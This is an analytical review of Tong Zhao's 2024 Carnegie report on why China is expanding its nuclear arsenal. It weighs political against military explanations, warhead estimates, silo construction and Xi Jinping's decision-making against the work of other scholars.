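# Tong Zhao's "Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy" (Carnegie, 2024)

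## The report and the nuclear buildup it set out to explain

*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* is a study of why China is enlarging its nuclear forces. Tong Zhao wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, which published it on July 17, 2024. Zhao is a senior fellow in Carnegie's nuclear policy program and at Carnegie China, its East Asia center. He has an undergraduate degree in physics and worked in Beijing before moving to Washington.

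Zhao argues that political considerations drive the buildup more than any particular military threat does. China's leader, Xi Jinping, expects a large and visible arsenal to make the United States accept the country's rise and leave its political system alone. Xi has also concentrated power in himself, so few people in the system can question that expectation. Zhao finds the resulting policy less coherent than before and less suited to China's actual security needs.

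The report has an introduction and four chapters. In the first chapter, Zhao traces Xi's decisions on nuclear forces from 2012 onward and weighs military against political motives for them. The second covers who makes nuclear policy in China and the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) growing interest in escalation management, the ability to respond proportionately to a limited nuclear attack and end the exchange on acceptable terms. Zhao then discusses how the U.S.-China nuclear relationship is connected to the two countries' wider political quarrel, and closes with seven groups of recommendations, some for Washington and some for Beijing.

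### The terms of the debate

A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack meant to disarm it and still retaliate with devastating force. This depends on how many of its warheads would survive the attack and reach their targets, which may be far fewer than it owns. When two countries both have this capability, each can devastate the other no matter which strikes first. This is called mutual vulnerability. China spent decades seeking mutual vulnerability with the United States, Zhao writes, and many Chinese nuclear specialists share the Western view that it discourages both arms races and the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis.

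Missile defense complicates this calculation. Suppose a country has 100 long-range missiles and a surprise attack destroys 90 of them. Interceptors that can stop eight missiles would make little difference against the original 100, but they would leave only two of the ten survivors. A defense much too small to stop a full Chinese attack can therefore still worry Chinese planners, who tend to reason from the worst case, as Zhao points out in *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, a set of lecture slides from early 2024. Accurate conventional weapons raise a similar worry because the United States might use them to destroy Chinese missiles on the ground without firing a nuclear weapon.

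Countries commonly protect land-based missiles in two ways. One is to carry the missile on a truck that also launches it, so that it survives if the enemy cannot find it. The other is to put it in a silo, a fixed underground shaft. Satellites can see silos, so they are protected by concrete and by their number. An attacker who wants to disarm a country with 300 silos has to hit all of them, including any that are empty. The mobile and silo-based missiles discussed here are mostly intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the United States from China.

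A country with many silos has a reason to consider launch under attack, which means firing its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before that attack lands. China traditionally kept its forces at low alert, with most warheads in storage. According to the Pentagon, it has now begun building the capability to respond faster. Launch under attack is formally consistent with no first use, China's 1964 pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, because the enemy would already have launched. But if the alarm were false, the intended retaliation would be a first strike.

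Zhao drops the term "strategic stability" because Western specialists and Chinese leaders use it differently. Western specialists use it for a relationship in which neither side has much incentive to race in nuclear arms or to use them in a crisis. Chinese leaders use it for the health of the whole relationship, by which they mean, first of all, that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. Zhao calls the first meaning nuclear stability and the second political stability.

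The confusion has affected talks between the two governments. After a virtual summit between Xi and President Joe Biden in November 2021, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced that the two leaders had agreed to look into starting a discussion on strategic stability. An American official would expect it to cover warheads, missile defenses and crisis communication, while a Chinese leader could reasonably expect it to be about Taiwan or American attitudes to the Communist Party. Nearly three years later, Zhao found little progress in official talks, and Chinese officials were insisting more and more clearly that the political relationship had to come first.

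### How large the arsenal has become

China does not publish the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. For decades the public estimates stood at around 200 warheads, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the stockpile in the low 200s. Independent researchers counted somewhat more. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) gives about 290 for 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. The arsenal has since slightly more than doubled from Zhang's figure, or roughly tripled from the Pentagon's.

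The change became visible in 2021, when foreign researchers studying satellite images found three fields of missile silos, about 320 silos in all, under construction in China's northern and western deserts, near Yumen, Hami and Yulin. Before then, China had operated only a couple of dozen silos, for older liquid-fueled missiles, and had tended to introduce new weapons in small steps and improve them as it went. Zhao treats the simultaneous construction of the three fields as what most needs explaining.

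When Zhao was writing, the Pentagon's latest report to Congress, from 2023, estimated that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads and projected about 1,000 by 2030. The independent estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (2024) agreed on the current total, counting about 440 warheads for existing forces and roughly 60 more for future missiles and bombers. Zhao's slides also include a Pentagon projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035.

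Growth since then has been slower. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 600 warheads in March 2025. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) raised the figure only to about 620 in July 2026. Of these, some 509 are for land-based missiles, 72 for submarines and 20 for bombers, with the rest meant for weapons not yet in service. Perhaps three dozen are on missiles ready for use, though that number is very uncertain. Choi (2026), in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reported in June that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also estimated 620.

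The Pentagon also described a slowdown in its December 2025 report, which Schneider (2026) quotes at length in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*. It put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and judged production to be slower than in earlier years, but kept its projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Schneider, a hawkish critic, asks how a "massive nuclear expansion" can be consistent with slower production, and the projection does look demanding. To get from 620 warheads in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 85 a year, but the independent estimate rose by only about 20 in the sixteen months to July 2026.

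The empty silos are the most likely source of further growth. China seems to have produced about 150 warheads for the three fields so far, and would need about 170 more to put a single-warhead missile in every silo. That would bring the total to around 790, and the remaining 200 or so projected warheads would have to come from missiles with several warheads, new submarines or other launchers. Any projection also depends on knowing what is in the silos now. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded about 100 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists, who monitor the fields using commercial satellite images, had not found enough evidence to confirm this, but they said the Pentagon might have learned it from human sources or intercepted communications.

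Even 1,000 warheads would leave China well behind the United States and Russia. Each has thousands, and together they hold roughly 90 percent of the world's total, according to *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (Cook, 2026). The Chinese government denies that anything fundamental has changed. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated its no-first-use pledge and described its forces as being "at the minimum level required for national security."

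### Two explanations Zhao found incomplete

By 2024, foreign experts were divided into two camps over the reasons for the buildup. One camp saw it as a reaction to American weapons. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, studied Chinese-language debates about the country's security and future nuclear strategy. A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the second also arms and makes the first feel threatened. Fravel and colleagues call this dilemma "entangled" because it involves both nuclear and conventional forces. American missile defenses and conventional precision weapons can endanger China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and China may respond by building more nuclear missiles. On this account, China still aims for reliable retaliation but needs a larger force to achieve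 it.

The rival camp thought China's aims had changed. In its view, China is a revisionist power, one that wants to overturn the existing international order, and is moving from its traditional restraint toward a more aggressive strategy that relies more on using nuclear weapons first. Zhao cites Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) in connection with this view. Their essay, *A Misleading Metaphor*, argues against describing nuclear competition as an "arms race". Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity with the United States, while others think it is preparing to coerce its neighbors or building a force for limited nuclear war. These goals would require quite different arsenals, so evidence against parity, for instance, does little to rule out coercion of Taiwan or Japan with a smaller force.

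The disagreement matters for policy. If China is reacting to American weapons, then American restraint, especially on missile defense, might slow the buildup. If China has adopted a more aggressive strategy, restraint could look like weakness, and the United States might feel compelled to enlarge its own arsenal substantially. Zhao accepts that American military improvements have informed Chinese thinking, and he sees both ambition and fear in Xi's policy. But he argues that both camps treat China as a single actor matching weapons to a strategy, and so overlook what has happened inside its political system.

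### What the evidence can bear

Zhao studies those internal changes mostly through written and spoken statements. He quotes speeches by Chinese leaders from Mao Zedong to Xi, party documents, editorials in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, and two editions of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that Chinese military academies produce for their officers. He also draws on private conversations with unnamed Chinese nuclear experts. This is a rich collection for a subject on which the government releases so little, and few writers outside China could have assembled it.

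Public language is good evidence of what the leadership wants its officials and officers to hear, and when. Zhao can show, for example, when the official goal for China's nuclear forces changed from "lean and effective" to "powerful". This language is much weaker evidence of how many missiles anyone ordered or for what purpose. Chinese leaders usually give general directions on defense and leave the details to others, and officers have reasons to repeat a leader's phrases whether or not the phrases describe a plan. Zhao himself thinks the missile force's recent slogans on fighting and winning wars may be displays of loyalty, and the same doubt should extend to slogans that support his thesis.

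Xi's private reasoning is even harder to document. An important source is a 2014 article by Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, that recounts remarks Xi made at a closed meeting in 2012. At one point Zhao cannot tell whether Sun is reporting Xi's words or giving his own opinion. One of the plainest statements that a weak arsenal invites American pressure comes from an unnamed person close to Xi, whom the *Wall Street Journal* quoted. Zhao marks his inferences by writing that Xi "likely believes" or "appears to reason."

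The private conversations have a different limitation. Many of the experts Zhao spoke to could not see a military rationale for the buildup, and he counts this as evidence for a political one. But he also reports that the government now keeps such experts out of internal deliberations, so they may be puzzled either because there was no military rationale or because nobody told them what it was. Their testimony is more useful for understanding how the system treats experts than why Xi wanted the missiles.

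Readers also have to distinguish Zhao's own views from the ones he describes. He sets out Chinese views at length and in their own terms, including the belief that the United States is hostile by nature, and he states that describing Chinese and American perspectives does not mean endorsing them. He tries to withhold his own judgments but sometimes gives them, as when he concludes that seeking political stability through a nuclear buildup is very likely to be counterproductive.

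Zhang also works from Chinese-language sources, many of them little used in Western scholarship, but reaches a different conclusion from Zhao. Zhang concludes that China's leaders were mainly concerned with whether their forces could survive an American attack and get past American missile defenses.

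## Political aims or military need: why China is building more weapons

Zhao accepts that American weapons have become more threatening to China's nuclear forces. U.S. warheads have become more accurate, American satellites are better at finding targets, and the U.S. military has tested one of its newer interceptors against a target resembling an ICBM. In 2019 the United States also left a treaty that had barred it from having land-based missiles with the ranges it would want near China. Zhao gives four reasons for looking beyond these changes: the pace of the American improvements, China's choice of silos, the surprise of Chinese experts, and Beijing's denials.

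### Four arguments against a military explanation

The American improvements came gradually and mostly in public view, whereas China started building hundreds of silos within a short period. China also did not greatly expand its arsenal after two earlier, bigger shocks. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missile attack. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that limited American and Russian missile defenses. Zhao allows that some of today's Chinese programs may go back to the Bush years, but that would not explain the recent rush.

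A poor country may need decades to respond to a threat, however. Zhao writes in his essay *The Bomb is Back* (2026) that Deng Xiaoping's government did not spend enough to ensure that China's only ICBM could reliably reach the United States. China also had less to fear from Washington in 1983. Zhang calls the United States a "quasi-ally" of China at that time and thinks Beijing came to see it as the main adversary only after 2011. The comparison with 2002 is fairer, because Chinese concern about American missile defense dates from the late 1990s, but China still had much less money then than when it dug the silos.

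Gradual improvements can also add up to a serious threat. In *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, Li Bin and Wu Riqiang (2024), both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, examine American programs that could reduce the harm from Chinese nuclear weapons by destroying or intercepting them. They count 44 to 64 interceptors defending the American homeland, a number that has grown very slowly in two decades, but the radars have changed more. A Chinese missile can release light decoys along with its real warhead. If every radar faces the oncoming missile, a decoy needs to resemble a warhead only from the front. In 2016 the United States and South Korea announced that they would station an American missile defense system in South Korea, where its radar would see Chinese warheads bound for America from behind. China would then have to disguise the backs of its decoys too, at extra cost,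 even though the United States had not added any interceptors at home.

Zhao argues that better decoys, missiles that maneuver, or flight paths that avoid American radars would cost less than silos as a way to get past missile defenses. He adds that Russia chose new kinds of delivery systems when it faced the same problem, although it already had a large arsenal and a treaty limited its size. He also grants that silos may help to prevent a disarming first strike.

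That concession matters because a first strike would leave fewer missiles for the defense to intercept. Li and Wu assume that the United States would fire four interceptors at each incoming warhead, so 64 interceptors could deal with 16 warheads. If a first strike destroyed nine out of ten Chinese missiles, each with one warhead, China would need 160 missiles before the attack to have the 16 needed to use up the interceptors, and more to do any damage. On those assumptions, 320 silos are not an absurd number. China is also pursuing some of the alternatives, including a weapon that would travel partway around the Earth in orbit before descending, so it may not be relying on the silos alone to overcome missile defense.

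Li and Wu would not recommend silos, though. They argue that hiding Chinese weapons helps them survive, but that the United States has so many more warheads that changing either side's total by half would make little difference to how many survived. That supports Zhao's view that the silos make poor military sense. But Li and Wu also describe American work on satellite radars that could track missile trucks, and on sensors in the straits that Chinese submarines must pass through to reach the open ocean. A planner who doubted that trucks and submarines could stay hidden might well want several hundred fixed targets as well, because an attacker would need 640 warheads to aim two at each new silo.

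Zhao sees another advantage in silos: China can build them faster than submarines or bombers. The choice suggests to him that someone wanted the arsenal to grow quickly. He suggests that reported defects, such as missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open, may reflect pressure to meet deadlines as well as corruption. This is good evidence of haste, but fear of an American attack could explain it as well as a wish to impress.

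Chinese experts' surprise is even weaker evidence, because the government tells them so little. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior specialists, some of them military, were arguing that China's deterrent remained largely credible. Zhao reasonably infers that the order must have come from the very top, but this does not explain why it was given. According to Zhao's later essay, the secrecy extended even to senior officials. In 2019 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, told an international conference that a policy of launching on warning would be incompatible with no first use, apparently unaware that China was pursuing that capability. The report also mentions limited internal debates over silos, in which the military's case for them prevailed over the doubts of some senior civilians.

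When the silos became public, Chinese state media said they were windmills and the government declined to comment. Officials later denied any significant expansion and said China was modernizing its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons." Zhao argues that if American weapons had prompted the buildup, Beijing could have said so and pressured Washington. Yet a government that wants its arsenal to impress people has little reason to hide it. Zhao answers that denial deflects criticism and gains time, while Beijing trusts American intelligence to see the weapons anyway. This is plausible, but a government building for purely military reasons would also want to finish its silos before anyone pressed it to stop, so the denials fit both explanations about equally well.

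### What Xi expects from nuclear weapons

Chinese leaders have long linked nuclear weapons to national status, which supports a political explanation for the buildup. Mao complained in 1964 that imperialist countries looked down on China because it had only grenades. Deng said in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites China would not count as a major power. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both wanted a missile force that matched the country's status, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of that status. But a desire for prestige cannot by itself explain the buildup, since Xi's predecessors had it too and kept far fewer weapons.

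In Zhao's account, the new element is Xi's belief, when he came to power in 2012, that the United States would resist China more strongly as the gap in power between them narrowed. By this reasoning, Washington might stop resisting and accommodate Chinese interests if it became convinced that China's rise was inevitable. Americans treat nuclear forces as an important measure of national power, so a larger arsenal should help convince them. This is how Zhao interprets "strategic counterbalance," the mission Xi gave the missile force. Chinese officials have not published an authoritative definition of the term.

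Chinese military writing gives the interpretation some support. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* distinguishes wartime deterrence from peacetime "static deterrence," which uses national power, especially strategic weapons, to maintain a long-term balance with an enemy. Li Bin has long argued that American confidence in nuclear superiority makes Washington more aggressive in general, and that even China's older, smaller force was partly a response to this. Li also co-wrote the article on American interceptors and radars, so at least one leading Chinese specialist sees no need to choose between the military and political explanations.

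The best evidence of Xi's own thinking is Sun Mingfu's 2014 account of the closed meeting in 2012. According to Sun, Xi told missile force officials that nuclear weapons would remain strategic, deterrent and political weapons, and spoke of their role in political, diplomatic and military struggles. Zhao finds it significant that Xi named political struggles first, but the order of three adjectives in a secondhand account is weak evidence. Xi's reported praise for Russia is stronger evidence. He said Russia had been right to put nuclear forces first while its economy declined, even though it had to "tighten its belt".

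Zhao then follows Xi's instructions, and the party and government documents that repeated them, over ten years:

| Date | Instruction or decision |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | Xi tells the Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called, to build a "powerful" strategic missile force. |
| December 2015 | Xi makes it a full military service, renames it the Rocket Force and tells it to strengthen its "strategic counterbalance capabilities." |
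| 2016 | At Rocket Force headquarters, Xi calls for faster development. |
| 2018 | Xi tells navy officials that China's sea-based nuclear forces must develop massively. |
| 2019 | A defense white paper adds strategic counterbalance to the Rocket Force's mission. |
| Fall 2020 | The party's proposal for the next five-year plan calls for "high-level strategic deterrent" systems. |
| March 2021 | Xi tells military delegates to "accelerate" the construction of these systems. |
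| October 2022 | Xi announces the goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system" to the party congress. |

The word "accelerate" was not in the 2020 proposal or in the plan published in early 2021. Zhao connects its appearance to the sharp decline in relations with the West in those months. But the silo fields were already under construction when foreign researchers found them later in 2021, so the planning must have begun before Xi spoke. Zhao regards the 2016 visit as a likely milestone in the decision to expand, and Zhang concludes that China set the scale of its new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. The two roughly agree on when the important decisions were made but disagree on why. If they are right about the date, the quarrels of Donald Trump's first term can explain only why the buildup sped up, because the decisions came before he took office.

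### Insecurity and ambition

In Zhao's view, Xi helped create the hostility he was preparing for. Xi concentrated power in his own hands and tightened ideological control. China repressed dissent in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and it put military equipment on artificial islands in the South China Sea after Xi had pledged not to. Western governments objected, and American officials began to describe the rivalry as a contest with an authoritarian system. Beijing treated the criticism as a pretext for holding China back and suspected Washington of wanting to overthrow the Communist Party. By 2020 the Ministry of State Security was reportedly warning that the international environment was the worst since the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and that China should prepare for armed confrontation. Xi could conclude that he had been right to expect hostility and that China needed more weapons sooner.

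This was a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the United States would have been friendlier to a more restrained China, which is hard to establish. Xi had expected American resistance as China's economy and armed forces grew, and some was likely however China behaved. China's conduct probably made the resistance stronger and more ideological, but nobody can say by how much.

Zhao argues that fear leads China to build missiles because of what he calls the power politics mindset, the belief that only a country's own material power protects its interests and that rules, persuasion and reassurance count for little. Wang Jisi, a foreign policy scholar at Peking University, has said the most common Chinese view is that American policy will not change until China is the stronger country. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington whom Zhao considers less hawkish than his peers, has attributed American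 hostility to racism. If the hostility is that deeply rooted, diplomacy cannot remove it and China has to rely on strength.

Zhao treats insecurity and ambition as parts of one mindset, because a leader who believes that only power brings safety will seek more power whenever he feels threatened. Beijing can therefore promote alternatives to the dollar, set up rival international institutions and build missiles in the sincere belief that all of it is defensive, while other countries see the same actions as a bid for dominance. The idea is persuasive, but it makes Zhao's theory harder to test, because almost any Chinese buildup would be consistent with it.

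### The precedent of 1964

Zhao finds a precedent in Mao's decision about when to test China's first nuclear device. China could test as soon as the device was ready, or wait until scientists had made more progress in turning it into a usable weapon and had produced more nuclear material. Waiting looked safer, because an early test would reveal the program while China still had almost nothing to retaliate with, and might invite an attack or sabotage. Mao chose to test early. He said the main purpose of nuclear weapons was to "scare people," and he thought China needed to scare its enemies soon. Zhao believes Xi has made a similar choice by prioritizing a quick, visible increase in weapons over military efficiency.

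The example shows a Chinese leader overriding technical advice for psychological reasons. But deterrence also works by frightening an enemy, and Mao had military threats in mind as well. Zhang traces the 1955 decision to build the bomb to the nuclear threats China felt it had faced during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises. The first test also changed China's position far more than any later addition could, because it made China a nuclear power. Going from 300 warheads to 600 is a much smaller change, so Xi would need more confidence than Mao did that it would impress Americans.

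### Whether China wants parity

Many American experts suspect that Xi wants as many nuclear weapons as the United States has. Zhao finds no support for this in senior leaders' statements. Xi reportedly spoke in 2012 of "asymmetric" counterbalance, and the phrase reappears in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. Zhao takes it to mean that China should strike at an enemy's weak points and need not match the enemy's numbers. In 2022 General Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the commission that runs the PLA, called for "selective development" of strategic forces. Zhao concludes that Beijing is probably proceeding step by step and reviewing its needs, which would leave room for other countries to influence the outcome.

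A government that denied building silos would be unlikely to announce a plan for parity, so the absence of such statements is weak evidence that China has no such plan. Stockpile sizes are better evidence. The usable American stockpile, at about 3,700 warheads, is still roughly six times the size of China's. In 2024 Zhao also pointed to the difficulty of producing enough plutonium and enriched uranium for a much faster expansion, but by 2026 he was writing that China no longer lacked the material means to pursue parity if it chose to. Zhang still considers parity impossible, although he thinks nuclear material is less of a constraint than people often assume.

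Under Zhao's own theory, Xi has a reason to want parity. If the arsenal is meant to make Washington treat China as an equal, matching the US warhead count would be an obvious way to show equality. A force intended only for retaliation has a natural limit. According to Zhang, China reached one in the 1980s, when its leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities and stopped building weapons and producing material for them. It is much less clear how many warheads strategic counterbalance would require, and Chinese leaders have not said.

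### Responses and rival accounts

Javed Alam (2024), a researcher at the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi, reviewed the report in the *Air Power Journal* and recommended it as a good introduction to the nonmilitary reasons for China's nuclear modernization. He thought Zhao had provided enough evidence for his argument, but most of the review is summary, and Alam does not test the argument against other explanations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) organized a discussion in October 2024 among Zhao, his colleague James Acton and Fiona Cunningham, a scholar of Chinese military strategy, on what was driving China's nuclear expansion and how to reduce the risks. Acton and Cunningham had both commented on drafts of the report, so they knew it well but were not entirely independent reviewers.

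The harder challenge to Zhao comes from work on the same question that does not respond to him. Li and Wu finished their article before his report appeared. Zhang, writing in December 2026, offers a complete alternative, arguing that China's nuclear force has always followed its leaders' choice of main adversary. In 1965, when China was at odds with both superpowers, it planned four types of missile to reach targets ranging from American bases in Asia to Moscow and the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969 made the Soviet Union the main enemy, China redirected the program, and the resulting force was almost useless against the United States. When the United States became the main adversary and its missile defenses and precision weapons threatened that force, it no longer met China's old standard of reliable retaliation.

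This explains the timing of the buildup without assuming any change in Chinese strategy, and it largely accounts for why China did not react in 1983. It still leaves room for politics, because deciding which country is the main adversary is a political judgment, and Zhao describes in detail how Xi reached it. Zhang and Zhao differ mainly over what Xi expected the new missiles to do. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on the defenses and counterforce weapons that the United States builds, while on Zhao's account China might continue even if the United States held back.

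### Events since 2024

China now displays its nuclear weapons more openly. In September 2024 it fired an ICBM into the Pacific for the first time in 44 years. A year later, at a military parade in Beijing, it showed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, China Daily reported. The PLA called the new missiles "trump cards" that protect national sovereignty and dignity, according to Zhao Lei's *PLA reveals nuclear deterrence system* (2025). A 2016 editorial in *PLA Daily* had described the Rocket Force in almost the same words.

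The parade fits Tong Zhao's argument that Beijing wants people to notice its arsenal. But the PLA has shown off new missiles at earlier parades, and any country that relies on deterrence needs its enemies to know what it has. In the Chinese commentary, a retired missile expert also gave a military rationale, telling Zhao Lei that the new DF-5C missile could carry several warheads, some of them dummies to confuse an enemy's missile defenses.

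Those defenses may soon be much larger. In 2025 President Trump began the Golden Dome program, which is meant to protect the whole United States from missile attack and would include interceptors in space. In 2019, his first administration still said that the United States relied on deterrence to deal with Chinese ICBMs. Golden Dome began too late to explain why China built the silos, but it undermines the argument that American improvements are slow and predictable. Chinese planners who prepared for a much bigger missile defense now look farsighted. Zhao suggests that American fears of Chinese parity, in turn, help explain projects like Golden Dome.

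Zhao has since changed his emphasis. His report presented the buildup as a departure from principles that Chinese strategists had followed for decades. In *The Bomb is Back*, he argues that China kept a small arsenal largely because it could not afford a big one. Mao compared competing with the superpowers to "a beggar competing with a king over treasures." The PLA has been open to American and Russian ideas about nuclear forces since the 1980s, Zhao writes, and under Xi it faces few barriers to acquiring what it has long wanted. He still thinks Xi holds a largely unexamined belief in the political value of nuclear weapons. But if the PLA already wanted a larger arsenal and China had the money to build one, Xi's belief explains less of the buildup.

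The essay also gives evidence that Chinese restraint was partly a choice. China developed a neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, in 1988 but decided not to deploy it. Deng and other senior officials also canceled two types of tactical nuclear warhead because they judged that such weapons would be too easy to use and that China needed to concentrate on deterrence.

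## How nuclear decisions are made in Beijing and what shapes its view of the United States

Deng could turn down weapons that Chinese scientists had developed, and he told officials to put the economy ahead of the armed forces. Zhao argues that Xi has lifted such limits. Deng, Jiang and Hu had tried to spread authority within the party, but Xi has demanded "absolute loyalty" and warned against "baseless criticism of the central authority." The result is what Zhao calls a "positive feedback loop," in which the advice that reaches Xi tends to confirm what he already thinks.

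### How the loop works

Xi's directions on defense are usually general, so an official told to build a "powerful" missile force has to guess how many missiles that means. Officials tend to go beyond what they think Xi wants, because proposing too few missiles could look disloyal and proposing too many carries little risk. Earlier leaders were skeptical when PLA strategists argued for a larger nuclear force, but Xi is receptive, and the strategists' advice strengthens his own inclination to expand it.

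Around 2016, Chinese experts held a modest debate about whether the country needed more nuclear weapons, but Xi's interest in a stronger force made it irrelevant. The senior civilians who questioned the missile silos worried about stability with the United States, especially if each missile carried several warheads. Such a missile is a tempting target because an attacker can use one or two warheads to destroy all the warheads it carries. These critics stopped raising their objections once the military had won the argument.

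Stricter secrecy rules also keep most civilian experts uninformed. Zhao writes that Chinese nuclear specialists now hesitate to discuss even published information with one another in private, and that they know less than foreigners about some parts of China's arsenal. Many Chinese security experts who do not specialize in nuclear weapons dismissed the reports of silos as Western disinformation. In their published work, Chinese experts criticize each new American policy and seldom examine China's, so a leader who consulted them would mostly hear his own views repeated.

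Zhao compares this with Zero COVID, China's attempt to stamp out every outbreak. Most of the policy elite privately acknowledged the damage it did, but public health experts could not challenge it because Xi had personally endorsed it. In such a system, officials show more loyalty by supporting a policy against the evidence than by supporting a sensible one. The government dropped Zero COVID in December 2022, after protests and heavy economic losses had made the costs impossible to ignore. But a mistaken belief about nuclear weapons produces no such daily evidence, and if a larger arsenal fails to change American policy, Xi can conclude that it is not yet large enough.

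Other research supports much of this account. Leveringhaus (2025), in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements*, notes that scholars have explained China's nuclear expansion mainly in terms of American capabilities and have written much less about how domestic political change shapes Chinese nuclear thinking. She names Zhao's report as an exception. She too finds that the expert community, whose members helped bring about China's signing of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and held talks with American weapons laboratories, has shrunk since 2012. She attributes some of the decline to retirement and pandemic travel restrictions, but also to the party's tighter control of universities. Leveringhaus relies on Zhao for some of this, including the experts' failure to foresee the silos, so her article only partly confirms his account independently. She is also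 more cautious than Zhao about the consequences, and warns against assuming that younger, more political experts will favor a larger arsenal.

Chinese specialists may have worried more about their country's deterrent than Zhao's account of their surprise suggests. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a survey by the American research organization CNA that focuses on 2017 to 2022, found many Chinese authors arguing that new military technology was making the small arsenal less reliable. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the survey found none who advocated parity with the United States. If writers simply competed to exceed Xi's wishes, one might expect at least a few to have advocated it.

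Cheng, who wrote the paper at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also describes a "robust internal debate" over no first use. Much of the support for this comes from retired generals writing in 2013 and 2018 and from a master's student, so it is weak evidence about whether a serving official could question Xi's policy today. Official military writing does show Xi's growing influence. American analysts who compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of *The Science of Military Strategy* found more quotations from Xi in the later one and fewer from past leaders other than Mao. The later edition also no longer referred to limits on China's nuclear forces.

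The start of the loop is harder to identify. Zhao traces it to Xi's belief in the political value of nuclear weapons, but he writes in a later essay that the PLA wanted a more capable force long before Xi took power, so the generals may have persuaded Xi as much as he encouraged them.

### Information and perception gaps

Many Chinese experts share Beijing's view of the United States, so giving them more freedom to speak would not be enough to correct it. Zhao traces this to decades of censorship, during which Chinese and Western societies have learned different things about the same events. He writes that most Chinese people sincerely believe Western governments invented the reports of reeducation camps and forced labor in Xinjiang. Anyone who believes that will reasonably conclude that those governments have no scruples and that diplomacy with them is a waste of time.

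Zhao concludes from private conversations that most Chinese foreign and security policy experts, including biosecurity specialists, believe the United States has conducted illegal biological weapons research at laboratories it supports in Ukraine and many other countries. They treat American denials as further proof of dishonesty and argue that China must prepare for extreme situations by strengthening its forces, including its nuclear ones.

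In a less familiar example, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* claims that the United States is converting intercontinental missiles to carry conventional warheads. Zhao knows of no public evidence for this, but he thinks the mistake may have contributed to China's reported interest in building conventional ICBMs of its own. This case is more useful than Xinjiang or the laboratories for explaining nuclear policy because the false belief could lead directly to a new missile.

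China's official image of itself widens the gap. Xi told Biden in 2021 that the Chinese people do not have the "gene" for invading others. Zhao quotes Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, who argues that a country that thinks its peaceful intentions are obvious will see another country's military preparations as aggression, because it assumes the other side cannot really be afraid. Chinese officials also cannot discuss, even among themselves, whether growing repression at home and assertiveness abroad have made the United States more hostile. They blame that hostility on the changing balance of power and America's "hegemonic" culture. American experts reply that China's growth began to slow in 2010, while American alarm increased from about 2015. But China was still catching up after its growth slowed, so the timing does not rule out the Chinese explanation.

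Zhao says that senior leaders are "equally vulnerable" to this information environment. His thesis depends more on this claim than on what the public believes, but he has much less evidence for it. He does not know what Xi reads, and his argument makes it plausible that Xi is misinformed but does not prove it. He reasons that Xi grew up within the system and has promoted its official narratives as the only correct view of the world. He adds that classified reports may have the same biases as public ones, and that leaders may interpret even accurate reports through an ideology that nobody around them challenges.

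The Ministry of State Security's 2020 warning is a rare example of what reaches top leaders, but it doesn't show whether they also received calmer assessments. Officials who publicly supported zero COVID knew better in private, which is a reason for caution in inferring beliefs from public statements. Leaders who approved the camps in Xinjiang can hardly believe that the West invented them, but they may still think the camps justified and the criticism malicious. If so, they would disagree with Washington about how to interpret the facts, and more information would do little to change that.

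Jacob Stokes is more cautious about Xi's beliefs. In *Assessing China’s Nuclear Decision-Making* (2025), a policy brief from the Center for a New American Security, he judges that Xi probably sees nuclear weapons as a source of prestige and as increasingly relevant, but that Xi's views on how well they work are less clear. He recommends that American policymakers commission an intelligence assessment of how Xi sees specific nuclear crises.

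### War-winning slogans and the PLA's freedom of action

For decades, Chinese officials treated nuclear warfighting as an American idea and spoke of their own nuclear weapons only as a deterrent. Since the military reforms of late 2015, and especially since 2017, the Rocket Force has adopted slogans such as "deter war, fight war, stop war, and win war." This could be partly because the force also operates conventional missiles. But officials now say that the DF-41, a nuclear ICBM, contributes to "strategic decisive victory," and in 2023 China's missile submarine forces promised Xi that they would improve their ability to fight and win.

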